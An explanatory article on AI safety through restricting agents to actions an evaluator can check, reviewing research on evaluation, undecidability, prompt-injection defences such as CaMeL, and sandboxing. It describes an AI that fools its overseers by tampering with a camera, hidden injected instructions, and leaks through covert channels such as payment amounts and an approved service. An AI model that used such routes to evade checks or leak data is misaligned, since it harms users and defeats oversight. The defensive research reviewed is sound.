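# Restricting AI agents to actions whose consequences an evaluator can check

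## Why checking an action can be hard even when the goal is known

Restricting an AI agent to checkable actions is an approach to AI safety in which the agent may take only actions whose consequences someone can judge beforehand. An agent is an AI system that chooses actions and carries them out, usually by calling tools. An action is anything the agent does that can change the world, such as making a payment, editing a file, sending a message or running a program. The set of all actions open to an agent is its action space. Current agents have a wide action space. They write and run code, browse the web, send messages and operate software for their users, mostly without direct human supervision, as Franco and Gershenson (2026) observe in *Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified*.

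The evaluator decides whether a proposed action may run, and can be a person, a program or another AI model. An action is checkable for a given evaluator if the evaluator can correctly judge the action's relevant consequences with the time and information it has.

An evaluator can know the goal and still not know which action will achieve it. A patient who wants only to get well, for example, may have no idea which of two drugs will work. This problem is easy to confuse with disagreement about the goal itself. Members of a hospital board may disagree about whether a new scanner matters more than shorter waiting lists, and forecasting won't settle that for them. Limiting what an agent may do is meant to address uncertainty about which action will work, and does little to resolve disagreement about goals.

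### A vault that looks safe

*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021), from the research organisation Alignment Research Center (ARC), gives an example with a very clear goal, which is to protect a diamond from thieves. The diamond is kept in the SmartVault, a building full of sensors and actuators. The owner can watch the room through a camera but does not know how to work all the actuators, so an AI works them instead. The AI considers many action sequences. For each one, a trained predictor takes the sequence and the camera footage so far and outputs the footage that the camera will show afterwards. People judge samples of this predicted footage, another model learns to imitate their judgements, and the AI carries out a sequence whose predicted footage looks good.

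Some of the sequences are simple enough for a person to understand completely, but many are far too complicated, which leaves the person with little to go on except the predicted footage. That footage can show the diamond on its pedestal if the diamond is really there, but also if the sequence swaps it for a fake or tampers with the camera. The owner may therefore approve a sequence that loses the diamond, despite knowing precisely what a good result is.

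The owner could add more cameras and point them at each other, making it hard to tamper with all of them at once. Christiano and colleagues think this is worth doing but would rather not rely on it. A sufficiently sophisticated plan might still get past the cameras, and they consider it dangerous to need ever more sensors as protection against the vault's own AI.

The simple sequences are easier to check because a person can follow the actions themselves and does not have to rely on the footage alone. ARC therefore imagines getting training data that people can label with confidence from a weak AI, whose behaviour they can fully understand and whose attempts at tampering are obvious. One could also run only simple sequences. Christiano and colleagues mention avoiding systems that select incomprehensible plans, but do not pursue this because they worry that such plans may work so well that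 somebody will build the systems anyway.

### What it takes to evaluate a plan

Checking a plan can be hard even with full information, although the camera in the SmartVault example makes missing information look like the problem. Suppose that a plan's result depends on 20 independent yes/no events, such as whether each of 20 suppliers delivers on time. The plan then has 2^20 = 1,048,576 possible outcomes, and an evaluator who spent one second on each would need about twelve days of continuous work. A plan that depends on 3 such events has only 8 possible outcomes, which the evaluator could check in eight seconds.

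Checking sometimes takes less work than the million combinations suggest. If each late supplier adds a fixed cost regardless of the others, the evaluator can find the expected cost by multiplying each supplier's cost by its probability of being late and adding the 20 results. The evaluator has to consider the combinations when the events interact, as when the factory stops only if certain parts are missing together.

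*The Computational Complexity of Probabilistic Planning* (Littman, Goldsmith and Mundhenk, 1998) analyzes how hard it is in general to evaluate a plan. The evaluator knows the goal, the current state of the world and the exact probability of every effect of every action. It only has to decide whether a given plan reaches the goal with a probability above some threshold.

A sand castle example illustrates the set-up. Two facts describe the beach: whether there is a moat and whether there is a castle. Digging produces a moat half the time. Building a castle succeeds half the time behind a moat and a quarter of the time without one. The plan "dig, dig, build" has a 3/4 chance of producing a moat before building starts, so it succeeds with probability 3/4 × 1/2 + 1/4 × 1/4 = 0.4375. A plan that digs until there is a moat, up to three times, and then builds does slightly better, at 0.46875.

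Two yes/no facts about the beach allow four states, and the sum fits on one line. Each further fact lengthens the description slightly but doubles the number of states. If the description lists every state, a computer can evaluate a plan in time that grows polynomially with its length. If it lists the facts instead, Littman and colleagues prove that evaluating even a loop-free plan is PP-complete, meaning that it is among the hardest problems in a class called PP. PP contains every problem in the better-known class NP, and computer scientists generally believe, without a proof, that no fast method can solve every problem in either class.

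One standard PP-complete problem is to decide whether most assignments of true and false to the variables of a logical formula make the formula true. This problem can be restated as one about a plan. Imagine a world with a single action, which sets the variables at random and then evaluates the formula, and where the goal is for the formula to come out true. The plan of taking that action once reaches the goal with probability above one half exactly when most assignments make the formula true. A fast method for evaluating all plans would therefore also solve the formula problem quickly.

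This plan has only one step, but a single action can have many consequences, so a rule against long plans is not enough to make an agent's actions checkable. When a plan can repeat its steps, evaluating it becomes PSPACE-complete even in worlds where nothing happens by chance, which is probably harder still.

These are worst-case results about exact answers, and an estimate is often enough for an evaluator. Littman and colleagues point out that a computer can draw random next states from the same compact description with the right probabilities. It can therefore simulate a loop-free plan many times and count the successes. About 10,000 runs are enough to estimate the success rate to within one percentage point, with 95 per cent confidence, however many states there are. That is precise enough when failure does little harm, but showing that disasters are rare takes many more runs. An evaluator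 needs about three million runs without a disaster to be 95 per cent confident that the rate is below one in a million. The estimate is also only as good as the world model, the description of how actions change the world, which Littman and colleagues assume is correct.

### Programs that no program can check

A computer with enough time could answer all of these planning questions. That stops being true once an action can run an arbitrary program with no limit on time or memory. Alan Turing showed in 1936 that no program can determine, for every program and every input, whether the program will halt. Henry Gordon Rice generalised the result in his 1951 doctoral dissertation. By Rice's theorem, no program can determine for every program whether its behaviour has a given property, unless all programs have that property or none do.

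The theorem does not apply to properties of how a program is written. *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (2026) gives the example of whether a machine's description has at most 100 states, which a checker can easily find out. Unfortunately, the theorem does apply to safety, because safety depends on what a program does.

Pérez-Acle (2026), in *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program*, illustrates the difficulty with a program that amounts to "solve this puzzle, then open the safe". The program is harmless exactly when its search for a solution never ends. A gatekeeper who could recognise all the harmless programs of this form could recognise every puzzle that has no solution, which Turing's result shows is impossible. One version of the program searches the even numbers above 2 for one that is not the sum of two primes, and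 opens the safe only if it finds one. This version is harmless if and only if Goldbach's conjecture is true, which nobody has proved or disproved. Pérez-Acle ran bounded tests of up to a million steps on it, and all of them returned "permitted". The gatekeeper already knows the rule, may read the code and has unlimited time, so further information would not help.

*Superintelligence cannot be contained* (Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues, 2016; published in the *Journal of Artificial Intelligence Research* in 2021) applies the same construction to a superintelligence, a hypothetical AI far more intelligent than any human. The paper assumes that somebody has written a perfectly reliable set of control strategies in a precise programming language. It then considers the "harming problem", which is to decide whether a program will harm humans when it runs on a given input. Suppose a program first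 runs another program in isolation and, if that one ever finishes, executes a procedure that harms people. The first program does harm exactly if the second one halts. A solution to the harming problem would therefore also solve the halting problem, which is impossible.

Alfonseca and colleagues call a machine containable if some control strategy stops it from acting when there is reason to predict harm and lets it act otherwise. This requires an evaluator that is both sound, meaning it never accepts a bad action, and complete, meaning it accepts every good action. A good action that the evaluator turns down is called a false rejection. Either property is trivial to achieve alone, since an evaluator can be sound by refusing everything or complete by accepting everything. The theorems rule out an evaluator that is sound, complete and certain to reach a verdict on every program.

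These results do not rule out such an evaluator for a chosen subset of programs. Someone who has proved ten programs safe can accept only those ten and will never let a harmful one through. A larger subset is the programs that can be written in a language without open-ended loops. Nobody can write the Goldbach program in such a language, because its search has no stated end. Checking may still be slow, but there is always an answer to compute.

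A sound rulebook, meaning one that admits only compliant programs, also rejects some compliant ones, and adding more rules won't eliminate these false rejections. Pérez-Acle proves that any sound rulebook of *n* bits leaves out some compliant program of about *n* bits. He advises the gatekeeper to stop trying to judge every program and instead look for a checkable list that contains everything it must admit and nothing it must refuse. The gatekeeper may admit or refuse the remaining programs as convenient.

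Alfonseca and colleagues acknowledge that some restricted classes of programs can be checked. They give the example of train scheduling, which uses formal verification, the mathematical proof that a program meets its requirements. They argue that formal verification could not help with a superintelligence, which would use unrestricted programming languages and powerful sensors and would take the state of the world as its input. They also argue that narrower systems would not be enough for work on epidemics, poverty or climate change.

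This last step is a claim about how much useful work a restriction would rule out, not a theorem, and it does not distinguish the agent's program from its actions. An agent can run any program and still be required to submit its proposals in a narrow form, such as a payment to a listed account or a dose within a stated range. The evaluator then has to judge only the payment or the dose, not the agent's inner workings. It is fair to ask whether an agent restricted this way could still do useful work on epidemics, but computability theory does not answer that question.

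Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2024), in *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment*, assume a perfectly specified goal, in the form of a judge function that returns true or false for each output of an AI system. They prove that no program can verify an arbitrary AI against this function. But a system that always halts always produces an output that can be tested. If the judge function returns false, the system can instead emit a fixed output already known to pass. Every output of the combined system then passes, though the system runs longer and may be less accurate. This guarantee fails when the model runs in a loop, as agents do, because the loop may never end and the judge function has been applied only to single outputs. Capping the number of steps makes the system halt again, so its alignment can be checked, but the cap doesn't ensure that the system is aligned.

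The construction is sound if a judge can tell a good output from a bad one, but the owner of the SmartVault has no such judge. Allowing only halting programs makes a verdict possible in principle, but it doesn't provide an evaluator who can foresee what an output will do once it reaches the world.

Real computers have finite memory and real tasks have deadlines, so nothing is strictly undecidable in practice. With a limit of *T* steps, every rule becomes checkable, but Pérez-Acle proves that a checker that is always right must use essentially all *T* steps on some program.

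Franco and Gershenson reach a similar result for agents. They model an agent as a fixed language model that asks a computer to run programs and reads the results. The safety of such an agent is undecidable in general, because it could run any program and request a dangerous one if the first finishes, and no general method can determine whether a program will finish. Limits on the agent's context, values and running time make its safety decidable, but the problem is then PSPACE-complete. They also prove that agents that are safe alone can be unsafe together, so an evaluator who has checked two agents separately still needs to check them together.

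Pérez-Acle simulated 2.2 million random programs and concluded that the obstruction arises in adversarial cases, not typical ones. This is reassuring about ordinary software, but less so about an agent that searches for actions its evaluator will like. The search can end up in the evaluator's blind spots even if nobody intended it to, as in the SmartVault example.

### What a smaller action space gives up

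Let *A* be the full action space, *C* the subset of checkable actions, and *U* the known utility, a number that measures how good the result of an action is. The loss from restriction is then

loss = (best *U* in *A*) − (best *U* in *C*).

Since every action in *C* is also in *A*, the loss is never negative. It is zero when a best action in *A* is checkable, however few actions *C* contains. Suppose *U* is the probability that the diamond is still in the vault tomorrow. If bolting the door is the best sequence a person can check and scores 0.90, while some intricate use of the actuators scores 0.97, the loss is 0.07. If no sequence scores higher than bolting the door, the loss is zero.

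The utility in the formula is known in the sense that everyone agrees how good each result would be. But the evaluator cannot work out the results of actions outside *C*, and so usually cannot calculate the loss in advance. The formula also compares the restricted agent with an ideal one that finds the best action in *A*, whereas an actual unrestricted agent with the same evaluator picks the action that looks best. In the SmartVault, that could be the one that tampers with the camera while a thief takes the diamond. Its utility is 0, so the restricted agent would achieve a utility 0.90 higher.

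One response is to strengthen the evaluator so that more of *A* becomes checkable. ARC mainly proposes to do this by training the predictor to report what it has inferred about the camera and the diamond, which ARC describes as an open problem. The other response is to leave the evaluator as it is and restrict the agent to *C*. This can begin with today's evaluators, but it means accepting the loss, however large it turns out to be.

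Restricting the agent and improving the evaluator are compatible, since every improvement in the evaluator enlarges *C*, the set of actions it can check, and can only reduce the loss from restriction. But if the action space *A* includes arbitrary programs, no evaluator that is itself a program can make *C* equal to *A*, so some restriction must remain if soundness is required. The restriction can be a list of permitted actions, a sandbox that holds effects inside a boundary until somebody releases them, correction of each proposed action by a trusted person or simpler system, or a requirement that every action come with a proof or with a justification the evaluator can follow.

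## Deciding which actions the evaluator can check

To restrict an agent to checkable actions, someone must correctly decide which actions are checkable before the agent starts work. They usually have to decide this for whole types of action, such as payments to known suppliers, because an agent can take too many individual actions to list. The natural starting point is to write down everything that an action of a given type changes, including side effects. A payment, for instance, changes two bank balances and the firm's accounts, may incur a fee, and may prompt the supplier to ship the goods.

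### Five questions about the effects

The evaluator can check an action if the action's effects follow from facts it already has. For a bank transfer, those facts are the balance, the amount and the account number, which it can look up. It can't check a price change this way, because the effect depends on how customers and competitors react.

The action should also end within a known time. A transfer does, but a script the agent wrote may run forever. A time limit solves this, but it can stop a script halfway and leave files partly changed, an effect that also has to be considered.

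Whether the evaluator can check an action depends partly on whether it can observe the effects. A bank statement, for example, shows whether a transfer went through. If the only evidence comes from something the agent can alter, like the camera in the SmartVault, the evaluator may never learn that it made a mistake.

A wrong verdict does more harm when nobody can undo the action's effects. Holding effects back until somebody releases them makes more actions reversible. Tallam and Miller (2025), in *Operationalizing CaMeL*, propose sorting an agent's actions partly by reversibility. Reading public or internal data would need only a basic check. Changing something in the user's own environment would need a quick confirmation if the action relied on untrusted data. Irreversible or externally visible actions, such as emails and wire transfers, would need full checks and multi-factor approval.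 They report no test of this proposal on an agent.

Finally, the action has to stay harmless when combined with anything else the agent may do, which is often the hardest condition to meet. The table applies the five questions to some actions of an office agent.

| Action | Effects follow from known facts | Ends in a known time | Effects are observable | Effects are reversible | Harmless in combination |
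|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Read the calendar | Yes | Yes | Yes | Nothing to undo | Only if the agent cannot pass on what it reads |
| Pay a listed supplier up to 500 euros | Mostly | Yes | Yes | Sometimes | Only with a limit on the total |
| Email a customer | No, the reader may react in many ways | Yes | Partly | No | Depends on what the agent has read |
| Run a script that the agent wrote | Not in general | Only with a time limit | Partly | Only with a backup | Not in general |

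If an action gets a "no" in the table, a narrower version of it may still pass. For example, instead of running whatever script it chooses, the agent could run the project's existing tests on a copy of the files for up to ten minutes.

### Testing the evaluator with bad actions

These answers are guesses until somebody tests the evaluator. The test should include known bad actions, to see how many the evaluator accepts, and known good ones, to see how many it rejects. If it accepts none of 300 bad actions, one can be 95 per cent confident that it would accept fewer than 1 per cent of similar bad actions. The agent's own mistakes may differ from the ones tested, though, especially if it searches for actions that the evaluator will approve.

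Althoubi (2026), in *Look Before You Leap*, ran such a test on shell commands, the typed instructions that tell an operating system which program to run and with what options. Althoubi took 1,986 valid commands from a collection that volunteers maintain and made four bad versions of each, one with a nonexistent program name, one with broken syntax, one with an invented long option, and one with an invented short option. This produced 7,944 bad commands, for a total of 9,930 covering 482 programs.

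The evaluator is a small program that makes three checks before a command runs. The first two are exact. The shell's own parser tests the syntax, and a lookup tests whether the program exists. Together they caught half of the bad commands and rejected no good ones. The third check compares the command's options with a list extracted from the program's help text. Adding it raised the detection rate to 95.8 per cent, but the evaluator also rejected 198 of the 1,986 good commands (10 per cent), all because they used real options that the extraction had missed.

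The tests that confirmed the bad commands seem less independent of the evaluator than Althoubi describes. The tests and the evaluator used the same parser to detect broken syntax and the same lookup to detect missing programs, so the evaluator was bound to catch every error of these two kinds. Its false rejections of good commands are more informative, because those commands came from elsewhere.

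The evaluator can also abstain on a command, which lets it through. Abstaining on one ambiguous class of short options reduced false rejections from 10 to 7 per cent without lowering the detection rate. But none of the damaged commands contained an error of that class, so the detection rate could not have fallen in this test. Althoubi recommends that the exact checks block a command and that the option check only warn.

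Four fifths of the commands in this test are bad, which is probably far more than in normal use. If only 20 out of 1,000 commands were bad, then at the rates above the evaluator would flag about 19 of them along with 69 good ones, so nearly four in five alarms would be false. Althoubi also tried 42 commands from a Claude model, and all were valid. That is too few to estimate how often real agents make mistakes, but it is no evidence that most of their commands are bad.

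### Edits that quote what they change

Althoubi's second test concerns edits to computer code. For each of 640 edits to 224 Python files, Althoubi first specified, independently of the checker, what the file should look like afterwards. Althoubi then expressed the edit in one of several formats and changed the file slightly, for example by adding a line near the top, as might happen after an agent reads a file but before its edit arrives. Because the correct file is known from the start, each trial can be classified as a success, a failure with an error message, or a silent change to the wrong place.

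After a file's contents had shifted by one line, edits of the form "replace lines 40 to 52" silently corrupted it in 99.1 per cent of trials. Edits that quoted the exact text to replace never changed the wrong place, but they succeeded in only 17.6 per cent of the trials with a changed file, mostly because the quotation no longer matched. Accepting approximate matches raised the success rate to 97.7 per cent, with silent errors in the other 2.3 per cent. On edits that changed several places, silent errors rose to 39 per cent.

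Althoubi treats applicability, the share of actions that the evaluator admits and that then work, as something to trade against safety. A stricter version accepts an approximate match only if it is very similar to the quotation and clearly better than the runner-up. It made one silent error in 8,320 trials, but it applied only 51 per cent of single edits to changed files, compared with 98 per cent for the looser version. The looser version may be fine if good tests will catch wrong edits, but not if nobody will check them.

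Redesigning an agent's tools can enlarge *C*, the set of checkable actions, much as improving the evaluator can. When the agent states its action using a quotation instead of a line number, the same evaluator has something to compare with the file. Althoubi suggests asking of any type of action whether violating some property would make it definitely wrong, and whether it contains something to match against the world. For instance, a request to another program can follow a fixed format that a checker tests before the request is sent.

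Althoubi acknowledges that the method does not check whether the intended change is correct. A well-formed command that deletes the wrong folder passes every check, and so does an edit that puts a mistake in the right place. The method also assumes that the agent may make mistakes but does not try to game the check. It removes one class of errors in about 2.5 milliseconds per command. However, an action that passes is still not fully checkable, because somebody has to judge its consequences.

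### Single calls, plans and whole tasks

Suppose an agent may transfer up to 500 euros at a time. Ten transfers of 490 euros each satisfy the rule but move 4,900 euros in total. The evaluator can judge every transfer correctly and still allow a loss it would not have approved as a single payment.

A running total fixes this particular problem. With an additional limit of 1,000 euros a day, the evaluator accepts the first two transfers, which come to 980 euros, and refuses the third, which would bring the total to 1,470. The evaluator has to keep this total for the account rather than for each agent, since three agents with separate totals could still move 2,940 euros between them. The new limit also rejects some legitimate payments, such as a pair of 500 and 510 euros on the same day, even if the first rule allowed the larger one.

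For most combinations of actions, the evaluator can't work out the combined effect by adding up the separate effects. Odersky, Zhao and colleagues (2026) point out in *Tracking Capabilities for Safer Agents* that an agent might read a secret in one step and send it out in a later one, even if each step is permitted. Listing the dangerous combinations soon becomes impractical. Twenty types of action form 190 pairs and 1,140 groups of three, before considering order, repetition or the details of each action. The evaluator therefore needs either a quantity it can add up across actions or a general rule about which information may go where.

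An evaluator that checks individual tool calls has the exact details of each one, such as the amount and recipient of a payment, and the check works however the agent arrived at the call. But the evaluator can miss a harmful sequence of calls unless it keeps a record of earlier ones.

An evaluator that receives the whole plan can see all ten transfers before the first one runs. But the agent has to write the plan before it knows what it will find, so the plan needs branches for different situations. With 20 yes/no branches, the evaluator faces the same problem as with the 20 suppliers. A plan can also leave amounts or recipients open until it runs, so approving such a plan does not establish that each call is acceptable.

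The goal usually concerns the whole task, such as arranging a trip to Lyon for less than 800 euros. An evaluator must look at the whole task to tell whether a cheap flight and a cheap hotel on different dates make a useful trip. But if the evaluator waits for the finished result, the agent will already have bought the tickets, and if it approves the task in advance, it won't have checked any of the steps. It often makes sense to evaluate at several levels, by approving a plan, checking the actual details of each call, and keeping a running total for the task.

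### Rules that a model fills in

Having a language model propose the rules for every type of action saves some of the work of writing them. *MetaAct* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) does this for agents in simulated environments. In ScienceWorld, a text-based game of school science experiments, some tasks require the agent to select the thermometer before the object it wants to measure. Selecting the object first can end the game immediately.

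The model receives records of failed and successful runs, then chooses one of six rule types and fills it in. One type enforces an order between two actions, which covers the thermometer case. Others block an action that has just had no effect or whose effect has already occurred, stop the agent from returning to an earlier location, work out what a vague phrase such as "the substance" refers to, or limit an action to objects relevant to the goal. A fixed program, not the model, turns the completed rule into a filter that removes forbidden actions from the agent's options, so the model can only go wrong by choosing an unsuitable rule or filling in the wrong values.

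Before using a rule, MetaAct replays it against the recorded runs. The rule must block an action in at least 30 per cent of the failed runs while blocking few useful actions. Successful runs were essential, because in an early experiment a model that had seen only failures proposed a rule that wrongly blocked 61.4 per cent of successful runs. On new recordings, the final system's accepted rules harmfully blocked useful actions in 6.5 per cent of cases, compared with 23.1 per cent for rejected rules.

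When compiled rules blocked the agent's actions, the share of ScienceWorld runs that violated a rule fell from 70 per cent to zero, and the average score rose by 10.1 points. In WebShop, a simulated online shop, violations fell from 40 to 1 per cent and the score rose by 8 points. Telling the agent the same rules in words left the violation rate at 70 per cent in ScienceWorld and 39 per cent in WebShop. Zhao and colleagues counted violations with the same compiled rules that blocked the actions, so the low rates mainly confirm that the filter works. The higher scores are better evidence that the rules are useful, though they come from only 60 ScienceWorld runs and 100 WebShop runs.

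The menu limits what the rules can prevent. None of its six types adds up amounts, for example, so no rule could set a daily limit on transfers. An earlier menu had five types, and seven of ten rejected proposals described a failure it could not express, in which the agent wandered away from where it had to work. Zhao and colleagues added a sixth type for this, but the number of tasks with an accepted rule hardly changed. Most rejected proposals, 71 per cent in a larger sample, did not block any action in the failed runs, although the model could often describe what had gone wrong.

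Combining rules can also restrict the agent too much. A rule set written for a single task blocked about 35 per cent of proposed actions. When Zhao and colleagues added rules with overlapping scopes, the share rose to 51 per cent, and the filter blocked over half of the actions in more than a third of runs.

MetaAct removes actions that resemble past failures and permits all others, including bad actions unlike any past failure, so it does not restrict the agent to checkable actions. It also learns a rule only after a failure has occurred, which is acceptable in a simulated laboratory but not when the first failure could empty a bank account.

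### Fixing the plan before reading untrusted text

*Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (Debenedetti et al., 2025) introduced CaMeL, which restricts the agent at the level of its plan. CaMeL addresses prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions in an email or web page and the agent follows them as if they came from its user.

CaMeL divides the work between two language models. The first receives the user's request but none of the untrusted text, and writes a program that specifies which tools to call and in what order. If the user wants a summary of meeting notes sent to a colleague, the program finds the notes, has them summarised and sends the result. The second model reads the notes and writes the summary but cannot call tools. A separate interpreter runs the program, tracks where each piece of data came from, and checks each tool call against security policies.

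An instruction hidden in the notes may therefore distort the summary but cannot add a second email to the plan. It can still influence the content of a permitted email or which planned branch the program takes, and the policies are meant to limit the resulting damage.

Estimates of how many tasks CaMeL completes vary widely. Most concern AgentDojo, a benchmark of office, banking, messaging and travel tasks. Tallam and Miller give a completion rate of 67 per cent, but the reference they give for it is for a different paper. Odersky and colleagues reprint results for two models. With OpenAI's o4-mini, CaMeL completed between 62.5 and 81.4 per cent of tasks, depending on the domain. With Gemini 2.5 Pro, it completed around half of the tasks in three domains but only 1.4 per cent in travel. *SecureClaw* (2026), which presents a competing system, reports that an adapted version of CaMeL completed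 29 of 97 tasks without attacks, compared with 59 for SecureClaw. None of 629 attempted attacks on CaMeL succeeded. The adaptation may account for some of the low completion rate, and none of these figures shows how the same model would have done without CaMeL.

Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026), in *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, compared five models with and without CaMeL on a version of AgentDojo in which several agents work together. CaMeL reduced the average success rate of attacks from 12.9 to 0.2 per cent. It also lowered task success substantially, though less for the strongest models, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5. Most of the added failures happened because the agent had committed to a plan before seeing the data and could not add a step it later needed. GPT-5.5 resisted every attack in this benchmark even without CaMeL, though Peters-Gill and colleagues caution that stronger attacks might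 still succeed.

They also found that combining agents can create a vulnerability even when each one follows its own fixed plan correctly. If one agent includes untrusted text in its instructions to another, the second will treat that text as trusted when it makes its plan. Keeping instructions and data separate between agents, as well as within each one, stopped all the remaining attacks in the benchmark.

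A fixed plan is harder to write when the agent operates a computer through its screen. In *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too*, Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues (2026) found that AgentDojo plans contain about 5 tool calls and 4 branches on average, while their plans for computer use contain about 41 tool calls and 40 branches. Roughly half of a computer-use plan covers situations that do not arise in a given run. Of 109 tasks that a Claude Sonnet 4.5 agent could do without the restriction, the restricted version completed 31 at the first attempt and 62 (57 per cent) in at least one of five attempts. The comparison is somewhat unfair to the restricted version because it excludes tasks that only that version can do, but allowing it five attempts is generous.

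The restricted agent used 1.88 times as many tokens (the units of text a model processes) as the unrestricted one. A variant that planned one step at a time, still without showing the planner untrusted text, used 29.6 times as many because the planner had to reread the whole history at every step.

Foerster and colleagues point out that a person can inspect and approve a complete plan before it runs. This is easier when the plan consists of calls such as "send this email to Julie" than when it consists of clicks at certain coordinates, because the effect of a click depends on what is on the screen. An evaluator may therefore be unable to judge a plan of 40 clicks, even if every click is fixed in advance.

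In TACIT, a system by Odersky and colleagues, the agent writes a short program, sees the permitted results and then writes the next one, instead of fixing the whole plan in advance. A compiler checks each program before it runs. The program's types record which files, network connections and other resources each part can use, and the compiler accepts code that processes secret data only if that code cannot send the data anywhere. The data stays marked as secret between programs, which addresses the risk that an agent reads a secret in one step and leaks it in the next.

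In 131 trials with each of two models, TACIT let no secrets into the agent's output. Without the protection, secrets leaked in 1.5 per cent of trials with one model and 8.4 per cent with the other. The restriction hardly affected ordinary work. On a benchmark of customer-service tasks, three models scored 0.8 to 3.7 percentage points higher with TACIT than with normal tool calls. The one model tested on software repairs fell from 43.3 to 41.7 per cent. TACIT did not always do better than CaMeL. With o4-mini, it completed 52.9 per cent of AgentDojo's office tasks, while CaMeL completed 81.4 per cent. Like Althoubi's checks, TACIT does not determine whether the agent's answer is right.

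### The checker inside Linux

The Linux operating system has used this approach for years. Its kernel, the core that controls the hardware and memory, lets users load small programs for tasks such as filtering network traffic and monitoring the system. These programs, called eBPF programs, run inside the kernel, where a faulty one could crash the machine or expose its memory, so a checker called the eBPF verifier examines each one before it runs.

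The verifier accepts a program only if it can establish that the program uses memory safely and finishes on every input. *SafeBPF* (2024) describes two passes. The first rejects programs that are too large or contain unreachable instructions, unbounded loops or jumps to invalid places. The second simulates the program one instruction at a time, tracking what kind of value each storage location holds. If a program adds two memory addresses, for example, the verifier marks the result as an ordinary number and rejects any later attempt to use it as an address.

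The verifier has to cover every path through the program without taking too long, so it approximates. It mostly tracks the possible range of each value separately and can miss how two values are related. Suppose *x* lies between 0 and 10 and *y* equals 10 − *x*. Their sum is always 10, but the separate ranges allow any sum from 0 to 20. A verifier that tracks only the ranges will reject a program that uses this sum to pick an item from a list of 16, even though the program always picks a valid one.

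The same source code can also pass or fail depending on how a compiler translates it. *Characterizing and Bridging the Diagnostic Gap in eBPF Verifier Rejections* (2026) describes a correct program of a few lines that the verifier rejects when the compiler does not optimise it. The error message identifies the instruction where the check failed, but the verifier may have lost the necessary information much earlier, and the developer has to work out where.

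*Safe and usable kernel extensions with Rex* (2025) examines 72 changes that developers made to get programs in popular eBPF projects past the verifier. The original program was safe in all 72 cases. Some developers had to rewrite code in a lower-level language or simplify it. The developers of BMC, which speeds up a widely used data store, had to split their program into seven. These cases show how much extra work false rejections can cause, but not how common they are, because the analysis selected changes that dealt with verifier problems.

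Linux developers started with a small set of programs that the verifier could check and allowed more as it improved. Until 2019, a program could have at most 4,096 instructions and no loops. The kernel now accepts up to a million instructions from privileged users, as well as loops that the verifier can show will end. The 4,096-instruction limit still applies to unprivileged users.

A more capable verifier is also more complicated, and its mistakes can be dangerous. *The eBPF Runtime in the Linux Kernel* (2024) notes that a logical error in the verifier, or a shortcut that skips an unsafe path, can let a harmful program into the kernel. Such errors are harder to avoid because the verifier's code is large and changes often.

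In recent research, software outside the kernel does some of the difficult reasoning and sends the kernel a proof along with the program. In this limited form of proof-carrying code, the kernel only has to check the proof. *Keel* (2026) reports that two such projects, including the eBPF certificate framework (BCF) from 2025, enabled the kernel to accept thousands of safe programs it had previously rejected, without changing the safety requirements. But the proof checker can have bugs too. Keel's developers found 13 previously unknown bugs while formalising it, some of which could let unsafe programs through, so they wrote a replacement and proved it correct.

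## Confining the agent to a sandbox and checking what leaves it

A sandbox keeps an agent's effects inside its boundary, so the evaluator can let the agent work and then inspect what is about to leave, instead of predicting every effect on the world. The eBPF verifier, by contrast, has to work out what a program will do before it runs.

A sandbox makes more actions checkable. An evaluator generally can't judge a script the agent wrote, but in a sandbox the worst the script can do is ruin a copy of some files. If it exceeds its time limit, the operator deletes the copy, along with any half-finished changes. The evaluator can also see the combined effect of the agent's actions in the final state of the files, without having to work it out from the separate steps. All this depends on the sandbox having no unchecked openings.

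### Programs that must not leak

*A Note on the Confinement Problem* (Lampson, 1973) considers a customer who gives confidential data to a program that somebody else wrote. The customer wants the program to do its job without passing the data to the program's owner. Confining the program means that it cannot send information to anyone but the customer, whatever its code does. Lampson accepts that some useful programs will stop working under confinement. He points out that a leak, unlike a wrong result, usually leaves the customer no evidence.

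A program that remembers nothing between runs and never calls another program is confined. Lampson calls this rule total isolation and considers it impractical because it forbids even innocent-looking requests to the operating system. Saltzer and Schroeder, in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975), similarly define complete isolation as a division into compartments between which neither information nor control can flow.

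A program that isn't totally isolated can leak information. Lampson sorts the possible leaks into three kinds, including storage and covert channels. Storage is anything the program can write and an outsider can read, such as a temporary file. Even whether a file is open can serve as storage. If the system refuses to open a file that is already in use, a program can hold a file open to signal a one and close it to signal a zero. Covert channels are effects not intended for communication, such as how much the program slows down the computer.

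A program can also leak data through a legitimate channel, such as the bill for its services. The program's owner has to see the bill, so the program could encode data in the amount. Lampson estimates that a suitably restricted form of bill would reduce the leak to a few bits or tens of bits. An agent that makes payments could leak data in the same way. If it can freely choose any whole number of euros from 1 to 500, each payment can carry just under nine bits, so six payments are enough to encode a 16-digit card number.

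Lampson proposes letting the customer determine what goes into such a channel. For payments, a program outside the sandbox could take the amount from the invoice, so that the agent only requests the payment. Covert channels are harder to close, because the operating system may have to slow a program down to hide how much work it is doing. Lampson suggests that a customer who can tolerate some leakage might settle for limiting its rate.

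Saltzer and Schroeder's principle of least privilege requires that every program and user have only the privileges needed for the job. It complements confinement, which controls what gets out, by limiting what a program can access. An agent fixing a bug in a shop's delivery dates needs the source code but not the customer database, and without access to the database it can't leak the records stored there.

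### Files, network, credentials and time

An operator setting up a sandbox first restricts the agent's access to files. Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* (2025) describes a sandbox for Claude Code, the company's coding agent, that lets the agent change files only in the project's folder. Claude Cowork, a related product for office work, runs code in a virtual machine, a simulated computer with its own operating system. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* (2026) explains that users choose which of their folders the machine can access, and can make a folder read-only or forbid deletions.

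Claude Code's sandbox connects to the internet only through a proxy, a program outside the sandbox that passes on requests to approved sites and prompts the user about new ones. Anthropic argues that a sandbox must limit access to both files and the network, because an agent could send out confidential files if the network were open, or alter the computer to regain network access if the file system were open.

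Approving a site can permit more than the operator realises. Anthropic learned that data could leave Claude Cowork through a service that the product had to contact to work. The proxy checked each request's destination but not what the request would do there. Anthropic now thinks of approving a site as permitting everything the agent can do through it. It also found that well-established sandboxing software held up, while the proxy it had written itself failed.

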